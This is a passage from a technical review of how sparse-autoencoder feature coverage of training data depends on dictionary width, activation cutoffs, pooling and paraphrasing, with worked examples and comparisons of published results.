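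Leask and colleagues conclude from the novel latents that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, and from the decompositions that the latents of wide ones are often not basic units. In their view, no single width gives a complete and unique list of features, and users should choose a width to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. The result still undermines any reading of coverage as a share of the model's own concepts, because it implies that no particular dictionary has the right latents to count.

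Bricken, Templeton and colleagues traced mathematics and physics latents across three dictionary widths and found that latents both split and merged from one dictionary to the next. So an analyst can't always work out which latents a narrow dictionary is missing by combining those missing from a wide one.

### Why training keeps splitting concepts

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that splitting results from the way an SAE learns, not from a lack of general concepts in the language model. The analysis concerns an idealised dictionary that minimises squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, where activations can't be negative and every direction has length 1.

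At an optimum, no small change to the activations lowers the loss. Dorrell derives a condition that any set of latents must then meet. For two latents whose directions meet at an angle $\theta$, it is

$$-\cos\theta \in \left[\min_{t:\,z_1(t)=0} \frac{z_2(t)-\bar z_2}{\bar z_2},\; \max_{t:\,z_1(t)=0} \frac{z_2(t)-\bar z_2}{\bar z_2}\right]$$

where $\bar z_2$ is the mean activation of latent 2, and both limits run over the tokens on which latent 1 is off.

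Suppose latent 1 represents dogs and latent 2 represents labradors. When the dog latent is off, there are no labradors, so $z_2 = 0$ and the fraction is always −1. The interval therefore contains only −1, so $\cos\theta = 1$. The two latents can coexist only if they have the same direction, which would make them the same latent.

An SAE can satisfy the condition by splitting, with one latent for each breed and none for dogs in general. It can also do so through feature absorption, where a dog latent fires on every dog except labradors. Both satisfy the condition because they replace a general and a specific category with categories that never overlap.

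Wider dictionaries split features further. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions reconstruct a token's activation with values of 3 and 4. A single latent pointing in the direction of that activation needs a value of 5, so it cuts the sparsity penalty from 7 to 5 with no loss of accuracy. In the limit, one optimal dictionary gives every data point its own latent, except that points in the same direction from the learned bias can share a latent and points close enough to the bias need none. These latents would represent individual examples, so we could learn little about concepts from their coverage. Actual SAEs are far from this extreme. The one that Li and colleagues use has 65,536 latents for about 113 million training tokens.

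Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. None of about 14 million pairs of active latents violated it on web text like the SAE's training data, but some pairs did on code and on French and German Wikipedia, where latents can fire for other reasons. One latent that encodes islands and beaches on web text fires inside nested indentation in code. A coverage estimate based on the web-text description could wrongly count a programming dataset as containing texts about islands.

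The theory's condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and it applies to plain dictionary learning rather than to TopK SAEs such as the one behind FAC. The theory explains why splitting is so common, but it doesn't predict how many features a concept will split into at a given width.

### Absorption creates false gaps

Splitting at least leaves specific latents that together cover the concept, whereas absorption leaves a general latent that doesn't fire on some of the cases its description covers. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give the example of a latent that seems to track cities in the USA but doesn't fire on New York or Detroit, because each has its own latent. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a latent for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and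 percentages once those have their own latents.

Suppose the anchor data mentions many American cities and the examined data mentions only New York and Detroit. The general "cities in the USA" latent fires on the anchor data but not on the examined data, so the estimate includes it among the missing features. A writer who filled this false gap would add more texts about American cities to a dataset that already had some.

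Under max pooling, one mention of Chicago would remove the false gap, so the risk is greatest for small datasets and for latents that have lost most of their cases. If a concept occurs in 1% of texts and more specific latents fire instead of the general one in 90% of those texts, the general latent fires on only 0.1% of texts. Its chance of firing at least once in 500 random texts falls from 99% to 39%.

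*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both splitting and absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs, using the first letter of a word as the general concept. The researchers trained classifiers to detect each letter from only $k$ latents. If the score jumped when $k$ rose from 1 to 2, they counted the letter as split. L showed such a jump, but N did not. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, and sparser SAEs also split letters more often. False gaps of this kind should therefore become more common, along with chance gaps, as a coverage study moves to a wider dictionary.

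### Merged concepts hide real gaps

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes a different error. When an SAE has too few latents for the concepts in the data, it tends to mix correlated concepts into one latent, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. They show this in a simple example, an SAE with one latent and data with two concepts. The second concept occurs only with the first, in 20% of the first one's occurrences. The SAE's latent combines both concepts, with the second at about a quarter of the first one's strength.

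The latent mixes the two concepts because reconstructing both roughly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often. If the concepts occur together less often than chance, the latent learns a negative amount of the second. In a similar theoretical result, Dorrell finds that an optimal dictionary with a dog latent but no labrador latent must mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent.

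Suppose that burglary requests in the anchor data often mention weapons, and that a narrow SAE has one latent for both topics, which responds mostly to burglary. If the examined data has many burglary requests but none about weapons, the latent still fires, so the estimate doesn't include weapons among the gaps. Conversely, a text about weapons alone may activate the latent weakly, which at a cutoff of 0 is enough to count burglary as covered.

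To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They then measured how far the old latents' directions had shifted along the new ones, compared with a copy given the same extra training without new latents. They subtracted the shift along random directions to allow for noise. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater at 4,096 latents and below, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the width that Li and colleagues use. Coverage studies at that width therefore avoid the most severe hedging, but they can't assume that each latent tracks a single concept.

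Chanin and colleagues also examined Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption by making the first latents reconstruct the activation on their own. Those latents amount to a very narrow SAE, so they hedge more. Switching to this architecture to remove false gaps in coverage may therefore hide more real gaps.

Li and colleagues compare SAE latents with clusters of the model's raw activations. They count a latent as covered if the data contains any text from the cluster most closely linked to it. Because one cluster may be linked to several latents, this merging can make a missing latent count as covered. Clusters were also less useful for writing data. The toxicity score after training was 45.57 with clusters, 50.61 with randomly chosen SAE latents and 62.60 with missing latents.

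SAE coverage, though described as exact by construction, is exact only for the latents of one dictionary. Compared with a wider SAE, a narrow one behaves much like a set of clusters. Bussmann and Leask mention a weekday latent in their 768-latent SAE that splits into separate latents for individual days in their 49,152-latent SAE. A dataset that mentions only Mondays would fully cover the weekday latent but miss most of the individual-day latents.

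### Can overlapping activation identify parent latents?

If an analyst knew which specific latents belonged to which general one, grouping them might reduce the effect of splitting. A common way to look for such parent and child latents is to check whether the parent is active whenever the child is:

$$\frac{\#\{x : f_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } f_c(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : f_c(x) > 0\}} > \tau$$

Here $f_p$ and $f_c$ are the activations of the parent and the child, and $\tau$ is a threshold close to 1. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) call this "activation coverage" in *Tree SAE*, but it measures the overlap between two latents, not dataset coverage. They find that overlap is not enough to establish that two latents are related.

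One of their examples is a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". The overlap test gives it three children. Two fire on specific kinds of time expression, and the third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent happens to be weakly active. Another latent is active on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning, yet most of the interpretable latents they compared with it pass the test as its children.

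If an analyst grouped latents by overlap alone, a dataset with weekdays but no politics could count as covering the political latent. To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues train a linear classifier to detect the child's activations and treat the classifier's direction as the true direction of the child concept. The directions of both the parent and the child must then align with it:

$$S(f_p, f_c) = \min\left(d_c^{*} \cdot d_c,\; d_c^{*} \cdot d_p\right)$$

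Here, $d_c^{*}$ is the classifier's direction, and $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. The political latent fails this test, while the two time latents pass. Tree SAE builds both requirements into training and produced substantially more valid pairs than the other SAEs in the comparison, though some of its pairs still fail the alignment test.

Cao and colleagues treat overlap as necessary for a parent-child pair, even if it isn't sufficient. But absorption can remove that overlap, which makes the test least reliable for the latents that most need grouping. For example, a latent for American cities that never fires on Detroit has no overlap with the Detroit latent, so the test rejects a pair that a human reader would accept at once.

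### Li and colleagues' width test

Li and colleagues varied the width of their SAE while keeping the layer and $k = 20$ fixed, and measured the toxicity score of a model trained on the resulting data.

| Width | Reconstruction error | Toxicity score after training (AUPRC) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.1687 | 59.74 | Not reported |
| 65,536 | 0.1591 | 62.60 | Not reported |
| 131,072 | 0.1553 | 62.67 | Not reported |

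The score rises by 2.86 points from the narrowest to the middle width and then barely changes. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that their method isn't very sensitive to dictionary size, although the score at 65,536 latents has a standard deviation of 4.41 in their main results, larger than either change in score. The comparison doesn't include the number of relevant latents, the number missing or the FAC at each width.

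Scores can stay stable while coverage changes greatly, because the method involves finding the missing latents again at each width and writing texts for them. Suppose a dataset lacks only requests about theft. The narrow dictionary in the earlier example has one latent for theft, so coverage is 99 out of 100, or 99%. The wide one has ten, so coverage is 180 out of 190, or 95%. A writer adding ten texts would write all ten about theft in either case. The trained models could perform almost identically, even though the wide dictionary's list of missing latents is ten times as long.

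The toxicity score also responds only weakly to coverage. In a simpler setting, Li and colleagues trained only the classifier's final layer and wrote texts for 30%, 60% and 100% of the missing latents. The scores were 45.60, 46.62 and 49.12. Targeting more than three times as many missing latents raised the score by only 3.5 points, so a difference of 0.07 points between two widths can't show that coverage was the same at both.

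A direct test would encode the same dataset and anchor with each of the three SAEs. For each SAE, it would report how many relevant latents the anchor activates, how many of those the dataset also activates, and the descriptions of the rest. Repeating the count on random subsets of different sizes would help to separate splitting from real gaps, since chance gaps should shrink as texts are added, while gaps caused by a concept missing from the dataset would remain.

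## How much does the activation cutoff matter?

Researchers have directly measured how coverage changes with the cutoff, but not how it changes with dictionary width. Li and colleagues scored synthetic texts for five tasks at cutoffs of 0, 1 and 2. They compared their usual two-step method with a one-step method that leaves out the contrasting pair of example texts.

| Task | Method | Cutoff 0 | Cutoff 1 | Cutoff 2 |
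|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | One-step | 69.6% | 41.1% | 31.8% |
| | Two-step | 81.8% | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| Reward modelling | One-step | 76.6% | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| | Two-step | 87.8% | 52.2% | 42.0% |
| Instruction following | One-step | 85.2% | 56.7% | 47.4% |
| | Two-step | 91.4% | 61.6% | 52.9% |
| Steering: sycophancy | One-step | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| | Two-step | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
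| Steering: survival instinct | One-step | 42.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| | Two-step | 71.4% | 57.1% | 42.9% |

Raising the cutoff from 0 to 2 halves the coverage of the two-step texts for toxicity and reward modelling, and reduces it by about two fifths for instruction following. Coverage of the same toxicity dataset could therefore be reported as 82% or 41%, depending on the cutoff.

The ranking of the two methods is much steadier. The two-step texts have higher coverage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The methods tie in the other, sycophancy at a cutoff of 2, where each covers one of the five latents.

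The size of the lead is less steady. For toxicity, it shrinks from 12.2 points to 4.7 and then grows to 8.9. If each method covers or misses each latent independently, the 4.7-point lead has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so a second set of synthetic texts could easily reverse it. The comparison also involves only two datasets per task, both written for the same latents, so it doesn't show whether the eight datasets behind the correlations with performance would rank in the same order at another cutoff.

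### The same 214 latents at every cutoff

The FAC formula applies the cutoff to both the anchor data and the examined data, so the denominator should change with the cutoff. In the published percentages, however, it appears to stay fixed. All six toxicity percentages correspond to whole counts out of 214, the number of latents missing from the starting data at a cutoff of 0. The one-step counts are 149, 88 and 68, and the two-step counts are 175, 98 and 87.

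This is an inference from rounding, and the toxicity figures alone would support it only weakly. They are given to one decimal place, and about one in five such percentages matches a whole count out of 214 by chance. The reward-modelling figures are better evidence because the paper gives them to two decimal places. Only about 3% of such percentages match a whole count out of 312, the number of missing latents for that task, but all four figures at cutoffs of 1 and 2 do. The instruction-following figures also fit a fixed denominator of 2,004.

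The experiment with mislabelled latents supports the same conclusion. Its coverage of 72.90% also corresponds to a whole number out of 214 (156), even though the mislabelling changed which latents were missing. Li and colleagues give the one-step toxicity figure at a cutoff of 1 as 40.8% in the text but 41.1% in the table. No whole number out of 214 gives 40.8%, so the table is probably right.

The table is easier to interpret if the same texts were scored at all three cutoffs, because subtracting one cutoff's count from another's then shows how strongly the two-step texts activate each latent at their peak.

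| Highest activation in the two-step texts | Toxicity detection | Reward modelling | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 38 | 173 |
| Above 0, up to 1 | 77 | 111 | 597 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | 11 | 32 | 174 |
| Above 2 | 87 | 131 | 1,060 |

For toxicity, raising the cutoff from 0 to 1 removes 77 of the 175 covered latents, but raising it from 1 to 2 removes only 11 more. The choice between 0 and 1 therefore matters far more than the choice between 1 and 2. In all three tasks, between a third and a half of the latents covered at a cutoff of 0 activate only weakly, never exceeding 1.

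The number of uncovered latents grows from 39 at a cutoff of 0 to 116 at a cutoff of 1, and then to 127. With a fixed denominator, each list of uncovered latents contains the one before it, so the first 39 are uncovered at every cutoff in the table. But the lists at 0 and 1 have a Jaccard similarity of only 34%.

### What changes when the denominator moves too

Suppose an analyst applies the cutoff to both datasets, as the formula requires. Let $a_i$ be the highest activation of latent $i$ anywhere in the anchor data, and $s_i$ its highest activation in the examined data. The number of missing latents and the strict coverage at a cutoff of $\delta$ are then

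$$|F_{\text{miss}}(\delta)| = \#\{i : s_i \le \delta < a_i\}, \qquad C(\delta) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > \delta,\ a_i > \delta\}}{\#\{i : a_i > \delta\}}$$

Each gap thus exists only for cutoffs from $s_i$ up to $a_i$, which is why latents entered and left the missing set in the toy case. Publishing $a_i$ and $s_i$ for each named gap would let readers apply any cutoff.

Recomputing the 214 missing latents could move the two-step toxicity figure of 40.7% in either direction. The counts in this example are invented, apart from the 87 latents that the texts activate above 2:

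- Suppose the anchor data activates only 120 of the 214 latents above 2, and all 87 are among them. Coverage rises to 87 of 120, or 72.5%.
- The synthetic texts may activate some latents more strongly than any anchor text does, because the method keeps the highest-scoring candidates. If 30 of the 87 are of this kind, they drop out with the rest, and coverage is 57 of 120, or 47.5%.
- Other latents join the missing set because the starting data activates them only weakly. If 60 join and the synthetic texts happen to activate ten of them above 2, coverage is 67 of 180, or 37.2%.

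Recomputing the set could even reverse the ranking. The two-step texts lead by 19 latents at a cutoff of 2, so they would fall behind if they lost at least 20 more covered latents than the one-step texts did.

### Training results at different cutoffs

Li and colleagues also tried six cutoffs (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 4) when finding missing latents and writing texts for them. The number of missing latents fell as the cutoff rose, but hardly changed between 1 and 2. The toxicity score still improved between 1 and 2, then worsened at 4, where there were few missing latents left to write texts for.

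In this experiment, the researchers applied the stricter cutoff to both the anchor and the starting data, and they use this to explain the plateau. However, the list of latents may have changed even though its length stayed steady, since equal numbers could have joined and left.

The improvement between cutoffs of 1 and 2 has two possible causes, because the cutoff determines both which latents count as missing and which synthetic texts express a latent strongly enough to keep. Li and colleagues attribute it to the stricter filter on texts, which is plausible because many latents have weak maxima at a cutoff of 0. Separating the causes would require keeping the list of latents fixed and varying only the filter.

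Yang and colleagues ran a similar test of their selection methods, with subsets of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 examples. The trained model's accuracy on IFEval tended to rise with the cutoff and was generally highest at a cutoff of 10. Their SAE keeps up to 128 latents on each token, so at a low cutoff nearly every long text is likely to contain some weakly active latent that the subset lacks. The greedy method would then keep almost every text it examined, and since it examines the longest instructions first, it would come close to selecting by length alone. With a higher cutoff, fewer texts would count as adding a new latent.

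Both studies found that ignoring weak activations helped when choosing or writing training data, at least up to a point. Like the width test results, these findings are about model performance, not coverage.

### Why a cutoff of 10 can be lower than a cutoff of 1

Yang and colleagues found that a cutoff of 10 worked best, while Li and colleagues found that 4 was already too high. These cutoffs are not directly comparable because they have no common unit. If a trainer doubles every input to a TopK SAE, along with the bias that the encoder subtracts, every activation doubles too. The same latents stay active and the reconstruction is just as good on the new scale, but a cutoff of 1 now has the same effect as a cutoff of 0.5 had before.

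Published descriptions don't always make the scale of activations clear. Yang and colleagues describe inputs scaled to length 1, decoder directions of length 1, and an encoder that is the transpose of the decoder. Taken literally, these settings would limit an activation to about 1, apart from the effect of the bias, and no latent could reach the cutoff of 10. The inputs must have been larger when they applied the cutoff, or the encoder's weights must have grown in training. If each of the 4,096 coordinates had a typical size of 1, an input would have length 64, and 10 would be a modest activation.

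The SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) are at the other extreme. They were trained on text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector. In the paper's published examples for latents related to the word "transform", no activation exceeds 0.35. A cutoff of 1 would exclude all of these texts, including one that defines an electrical transformer.

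### Cutoffs that adjust to the latent

An analyst can avoid dependence on units by setting the cutoff relative to the activations, for example as a share of each latent's maximum in the anchor data. Latent $i$ then counts as covered if $s_i > \alpha a_i$, where $a_i$ is that maximum and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Doubling every activation doesn't change which latents count as covered. The denominator also stays fixed as $\alpha$ varies, because every latent that activates in the anchor data passes its own cutoff there.

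Counting a latent as covered once a dataset activates it at half its maximum in the anchor data has two weaknesses. If that maximum is only 0.01, an activation of 0.005 is enough, so noise can count as a concept. The maximum also tends to rise with the size of the anchor, since more texts provide more chances for an extreme value, and a small dataset from the same source will often fall well short of it.

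Another option is a quantile of the latent's positive activations, such as the median, which depends much less on the number of anchor texts. The table compares these rules for a latent that fires on 1% of texts, assuming its positive activations follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. It covers an anchor of 8,637 texts and a random sample of 200 texts from the same source.

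| Cutoff | Chance that 200 texts cover the latent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| The latent's median positive value | 63% |
| Half of its expected maximum in the anchor data | 15% |

The concept is equally common in both datasets, so the low figure in the last row comes from the rule and the difference in size.

To compare how common latents are in SAEs of different widths, Peng and colleagues set one cutoff per SAE, the median of all positive activations pooled across every latent and text. This removes differences in scale between SAEs but not between latents. A latent whose activations are always below the pooled median never counts as active, however reliably it detects its concept.

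The pooled median doesn't remove the effect of dictionary width either. At most half of the activations exceed the median, so with $k$ latents active per text and a width of $m$, the average latent passes the cutoff on at most $k/(2m)$ of texts. For the SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained, this limit is 0.39% at a width of 4,096 and 0.05% at 131,072.

The same paper uses two other rules. To find parent and child latents, it counts a latent as active if its value exceeds 0.05. For labelled data, such as words grouped by first letter or cities grouped by country, it tries every positive value of every latent as a cutoff. It keeps the latent and cutoff with the best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and tests the pair on separate data. The second rule comes closest to what a coverage estimate needs, because it picks the cutoff that best separates examples with the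 concept from examples without it. But it requires labelled examples of each concept, and coverage studies have thousands of latents without any.

JumpReLU SAEs already have a separate cutoff for each latent, the threshold $\theta_i$ learned in training. If the inputs are scaled up, the thresholds in an equivalent SAE scale with them, so counting every nonzero activation means the same thing at either scale. Yang and colleagues apply the JumpReLU formula after training, but they use a single hand-picked threshold of 10 for all 131,072 latents.

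A learned threshold depends partly on the trainer's penalty on active latents, and training adjusts it to reconstruct activations accurately with few latents. The best threshold for that purpose may not be the value at which a reader would agree that the concept is present. The TopK rule also imposes a cutoff, which varies from token to token with the strength of the competing latents. An SAE therefore still has a cutoff when $\delta = 0$.

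### Pooling

At a cutoff of 0, max pooling and mean pooling give identical results. Activations can't be negative, so the mean is above 0 whenever at least one token activates the latent. At higher cutoffs the results differ, as in the toy case, and longer texts widen the difference. The queries that Li and colleagues used to train their SAE averaged 178 tokens. In a text of that length, a latent that reaches 5 on one token and is inactive on the rest has a mean of only 0.028.

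With mean pooling, whether a feature passes the cutoff also depends on how much of the text concerns the concept. That may suit someone who wants to know a text's main subject, but not someone looking for gaps in coverage.

An analyst can also require a minimum number of active tokens. Jiang and colleagues require more than one in their main text, but only one in an appendix. Suppose a latent has a 0.1% chance of firing on each token, independently of the other tokens. In a text of 178 tokens, it has a 16.3% chance of firing at least once but only a 1.4% chance of firing at least twice. Real activations tend to cluster, since a text about burglary mentions it repeatedly, so the difference between these two chances should usually be smaller. It will remain large for latents that respond to a single word or punctuation mark.

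### Text length and the number of texts

Under max pooling, a latent's chance of counting as active can rise quickly with text length. A latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens has a 2% chance of firing at least once in a text of 20 tokens, 16% in one of 178, and 63% in one of 1,000. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between text length and the number of active latents in the Alpaca dataset.

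The paper uses the positive correlation between response length and the number of active features to help explain why a simple rival method, training on the 1,000 longest responses, works so well. It argues that longer responses contain more to learn from. That may be true, but the correlation would also be positive if the extra tokens only added chances for weak or accidental activations. Comparing long texts with random groups of short ones of the same total length would help separate the two explanations.

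If tokens were independent, a dataset's coverage would depend only on its total number of tokens, so 200 texts of 178 tokens would cover as much as 1,780 texts of 20 tokens. In practice, the short texts will usually cover more, because the tokens within a text share a subject. Reporting token counts as well as text counts would help readers tell a diverse dataset from one with long answers.

The cutoff also changes how many texts a dataset needs. If a latent fires on a share $p$ of texts, and the cutoff is the quantile $q$ of its positive values, the latent passes the cutoff on a share $(1-q)p$. Raising the cutoff thus has the same effect on coverage as making the latent rarer, which is also what splitting does. For a 95% chance of covering the latent, the number of random texts must be at least

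$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\left(1-(1-q)p\right)}$$

For a latent that fires on 1% of texts, a random sample needs 299 texts to have a 95% chance of including at least one activation above a cutoff of 0. It needs 598 texts if the cutoff is the latent's median nonzero activation, and 2,995 if only the strongest tenth of its activations count. An analyst who raises the cutoff to exclude noise but keeps the same small sample will remove some doubtful coverage but also miss some latents by chance.

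### The same problem in neuron coverage

Software testers faced the cutoff problem years before anyone measured coverage with SAEs. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates above a threshold. They modeled it on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. With a low threshold, a few ordinary inputs could cover most of the neurons, so coverage did little to distinguish a thorough set of tests from a poor one.

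*DeepGauge* criticised the shared threshold and proposed measuring each neuron on its own scale. It divided the range between each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data into equal sections, then counted the sections that the tests reached. It counted outputs beyond that range separately, as unusual cases. Using each neuron's own range made neurons with large and small outputs comparable, but the tester still had to choose the number of sections, and a larger number made full coverage harder to reach.

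Later researchers questioned whether high coverage was worth pursuing. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test inputs with and without the aim of raising neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to tests that found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower set of answers. But Li and colleagues found that writing texts for more of the missing SAE latents improved the trained models on all their main tasks. They studied training data, though, and didn't test whether a dataset with higher latent coverage is better at exposing a model's faults.

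## Do the same features activate when the text is reworded or the sparsity setting changes?

Often they don't. When researchers paraphrased texts for GPT-2, the less common latents they tested stayed active only 50% to 65% of the time, depending on the sparsity setting. A small dataset can therefore contain a concept in wording that fails to activate its latent, and the concept will be wrongly counted as missing from the dictionary.

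### The cutoff inside a TopK SAE

In a TopK SAE, a latent must have one of the $k$ highest scores to activate, even when $\delta = 0$, so rewording a text can switch a latent off by raising the scores of other latents. In most versions, the latent's score must also be positive.

Suppose a TopK SAE has $k = 3$, and a latent scores 1.2 on a token where the highest-scoring other latents score 5, 4 and 1.1. The latent ranks third, so it is active. If rewording the text raises the 1.1 to 1.3 and changes no other score, the latent ranks fourth and its activation drops from 1.2 to 0. In a JumpReLU SAE, other latents' scores can't deactivate a latent in this way, but a small drop in its own score can still take it below its threshold.

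Feature sensitivity measures how often a latent survives such changes. It is the chance that a latent active on a text is also active on a paraphrase of that text:

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; \mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\left[A_i(x') = 1\right]$$

Here $A_i(x)$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active on text $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\text{Para}(x)$ is the set of possible paraphrases of $x$. A low value isn't always a fault. For example, one latent in the SAE that Li and colleagues trained responds to the word "According" and should switch off when a paraphrase removes it.

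### A paraphrase test on GPT-2

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, 2026) measured sensitivity in TopK SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked by hand that each one kept the original meaning. They trained SAEs at three widths and three values of $k$, with three random seeds for each combination. Each figure in the table is the sensitivity of rare latents at one width or one value of $k$, averaged over the three values of the other.

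| Setting varied | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while average sensitivity differed by less than 2 points across the three widths. At the largest width, the same change in $k$ reduced reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction error alone would favour the less reliable setting. Common latents were much steadier, with sensitivity falling only from 0.998 to 0.956 when width and $k$ rose together.

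Huang and colleagues call a latent rare if it is active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, and common if it is active on at least half. In the widest SAE with $k = 128$, about 8,760 of the 11,892 latents that ever activated fell below 0.5%, and the researchers excluded these latents because each had too few examples. The average latent in the SAE behind FAC is active on only 0.03% of tokens, so most latents in a coverage study are rarer than any in this test.

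The latents in each group also change with $k$. At a width of 12,288, the average latent can be active on at most 0.26% of tokens when $k = 32$, but on 1.04% when $k = 128$. Many latents that were too rare to be included at the lower setting probably enter the rare group at the higher one. Some of the fall in sensitivity may therefore come from comparing different latents.

The exact sensitivity level is less certain than the trend. For SAEs with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, rare-latent sensitivity was 0.585 on the first collection of paraphrases but 0.467 on a larger, held-out one. It also fell from 0.793 to 0.585 as the training text increased from 200,000 to 10 million tokens. In another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was between 0.93 and 0.99.

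Huang and colleagues also departed from coverage studies by averaging a text's token activations into one vector before encoding it. FAC encodes every token and keeps each latent's maximum activation, so a latent has many chances to activate. Sensitivity is probably higher under max pooling, at least for texts that express the concept more than once.

### Which latents drop out?

A latent's margin is its score minus the cutoff. Huang and colleagues sorted active latents into eight equal groups by margin and counted how many left the active set after the text was paraphrased. In the group closest to the cutoff, 94.1% left. The rate fell steadily to 44.7% in the fifth group and 0.6% in the farthest.

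About 51% of latents dropped out on average across the eight groups. If the original and the paraphrase each activate 128 latents, they share about 63, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 32%. Two versions of the same sentence can therefore activate mostly different latents, even though the strongest ones nearly always stay active.

The researchers also measured how well the margin predicts which latents drop out, using AUROC, the chance that a latent that drops out has a smaller margin than one that stays. The AUROC was 0.728 at layer 8 and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The eight groups alone imply an AUROC of about 0.90 at layer 8, so the two results probably cover different sets of latents. The margin is informative in either case, and an analyst can calculate it without writing any paraphrases.

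Huang and colleagues attribute the effect of $k$ to crowding at the cutoff. The last latent kept and the first one rejected had scores within 0.01 of each other on 10% of texts at $k = 32$ and on 54% at $k = 128$. But when the researchers trained an SAE to widen this gap, rare-latent sensitivity fell from 0.585 to 0.428, even though the share of crowded texts halved. The reconstruction error also quadrupled, so this SAE may have been worse in other ways.

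A more targeted method, which penalises the SAE when a latent that was active on the original text falls behind other latents just below the cutoff on the paraphrase, did help. On held-out texts, it raised rare-latent sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555, while crowding, reconstruction error and the number of latents that ever activate barely changed. Two SAEs can therefore score almost the same on the usual measures but differ by about 0.09 in sensitivity. The method made almost no difference on Gemma 2 9B.

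Activation can also be unstable in SAEs that don't use TopK. In a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 61.8% of the latents nearest their thresholds stopped activating after paraphrasing, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away. Across all 9,174 cases, about 24% stopped activating.

### Why another study found the opposite effect

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) found that sensitivity falls with width and rises with the number of active latents. In Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Sensitivity also fell with width in smaller SAEs of seven types, including Matryoshka SAEs.

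Their test uses new texts instead of paraphrases. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent, ask it for ten similar ones, and count how many activate the latent. To check that the failures were real, human judges compared 62 generated texts that hadn't activated the latent with passages that had. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the passages, close to the 83% for genuine activating texts.

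| | Huang and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Widths | 3,072 to 12,288 | 65,000 to 1 million in Gemma Scope; 4,000 to 65,000 in the other SAEs |
| Starting texts | Any text where the latent is active | Mostly the texts that activate it most strongly |
| Test texts | Paraphrases | New texts with the same property |
| Activation measured on | Average of a text's tokens | Individual tokens |
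| Effect of greater width | Little | Sensitivity falls |
| Effect of more active latents | Sensitivity of rare latents falls | Sensitivity rises |

The two studies may disagree about the effect of width because they tested different ranges of dictionary size. Huang and colleagues widened their GPT-2 dictionaries only fourfold, and even the widest was small. When they widened an SAE for Gemma 2 9B from 16,384 to 65,536 latents at a fixed $k$, rare-latent sensitivity fell from 0.672 to 0.647, which is consistent with the other study.

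The two groups' sparsity results may disagree because their starting texts differ. A higher $k$ lets weaker latents into the active set, and Huang and colleagues test whether those weak activations persist. Tian and colleagues start mainly from strong activations at every setting, so raising $k$ mostly makes it easier for a new text to count as a success. Neither group tested this explanation.

The treatment of rare latents is a less likely cause. Tian and colleagues exclude latents with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, but a latent at the lower limit of Huang and colleagues' rare group would be active on about 10,000 of those tokens, so it would easily meet that minimum. Tian and colleagues found the same trends after adjusting for how often latents activate.

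In synthetic data with known features, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) shows that a higher L0 makes latents activate more often both when their feature is present and when it is absent. A coverage estimate could therefore rise with L0 partly because of false activations.

A clear description doesn't guarantee high sensitivity either. Of 1,347 latents that scored as highly interpretable on an automated test, 82 activated on half or fewer of the similar texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Researchers usually describe a latent from the texts that activate it, so they can't tell from the description which similar texts fail to activate it.

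### Extra words and different formats

*Beyond a Bag of Features* examines whole sets of active latents instead of one latent at a time. It compares sentences such as "This is a shovel" with versions that add one to five adjectives, such as "yellow", and records the latents active on the noun. The noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its original latents, and more adjectives led to greater losses. If latents worked like a list of properties, "shovel" would have kept all its original latents and gained some for "yellow".

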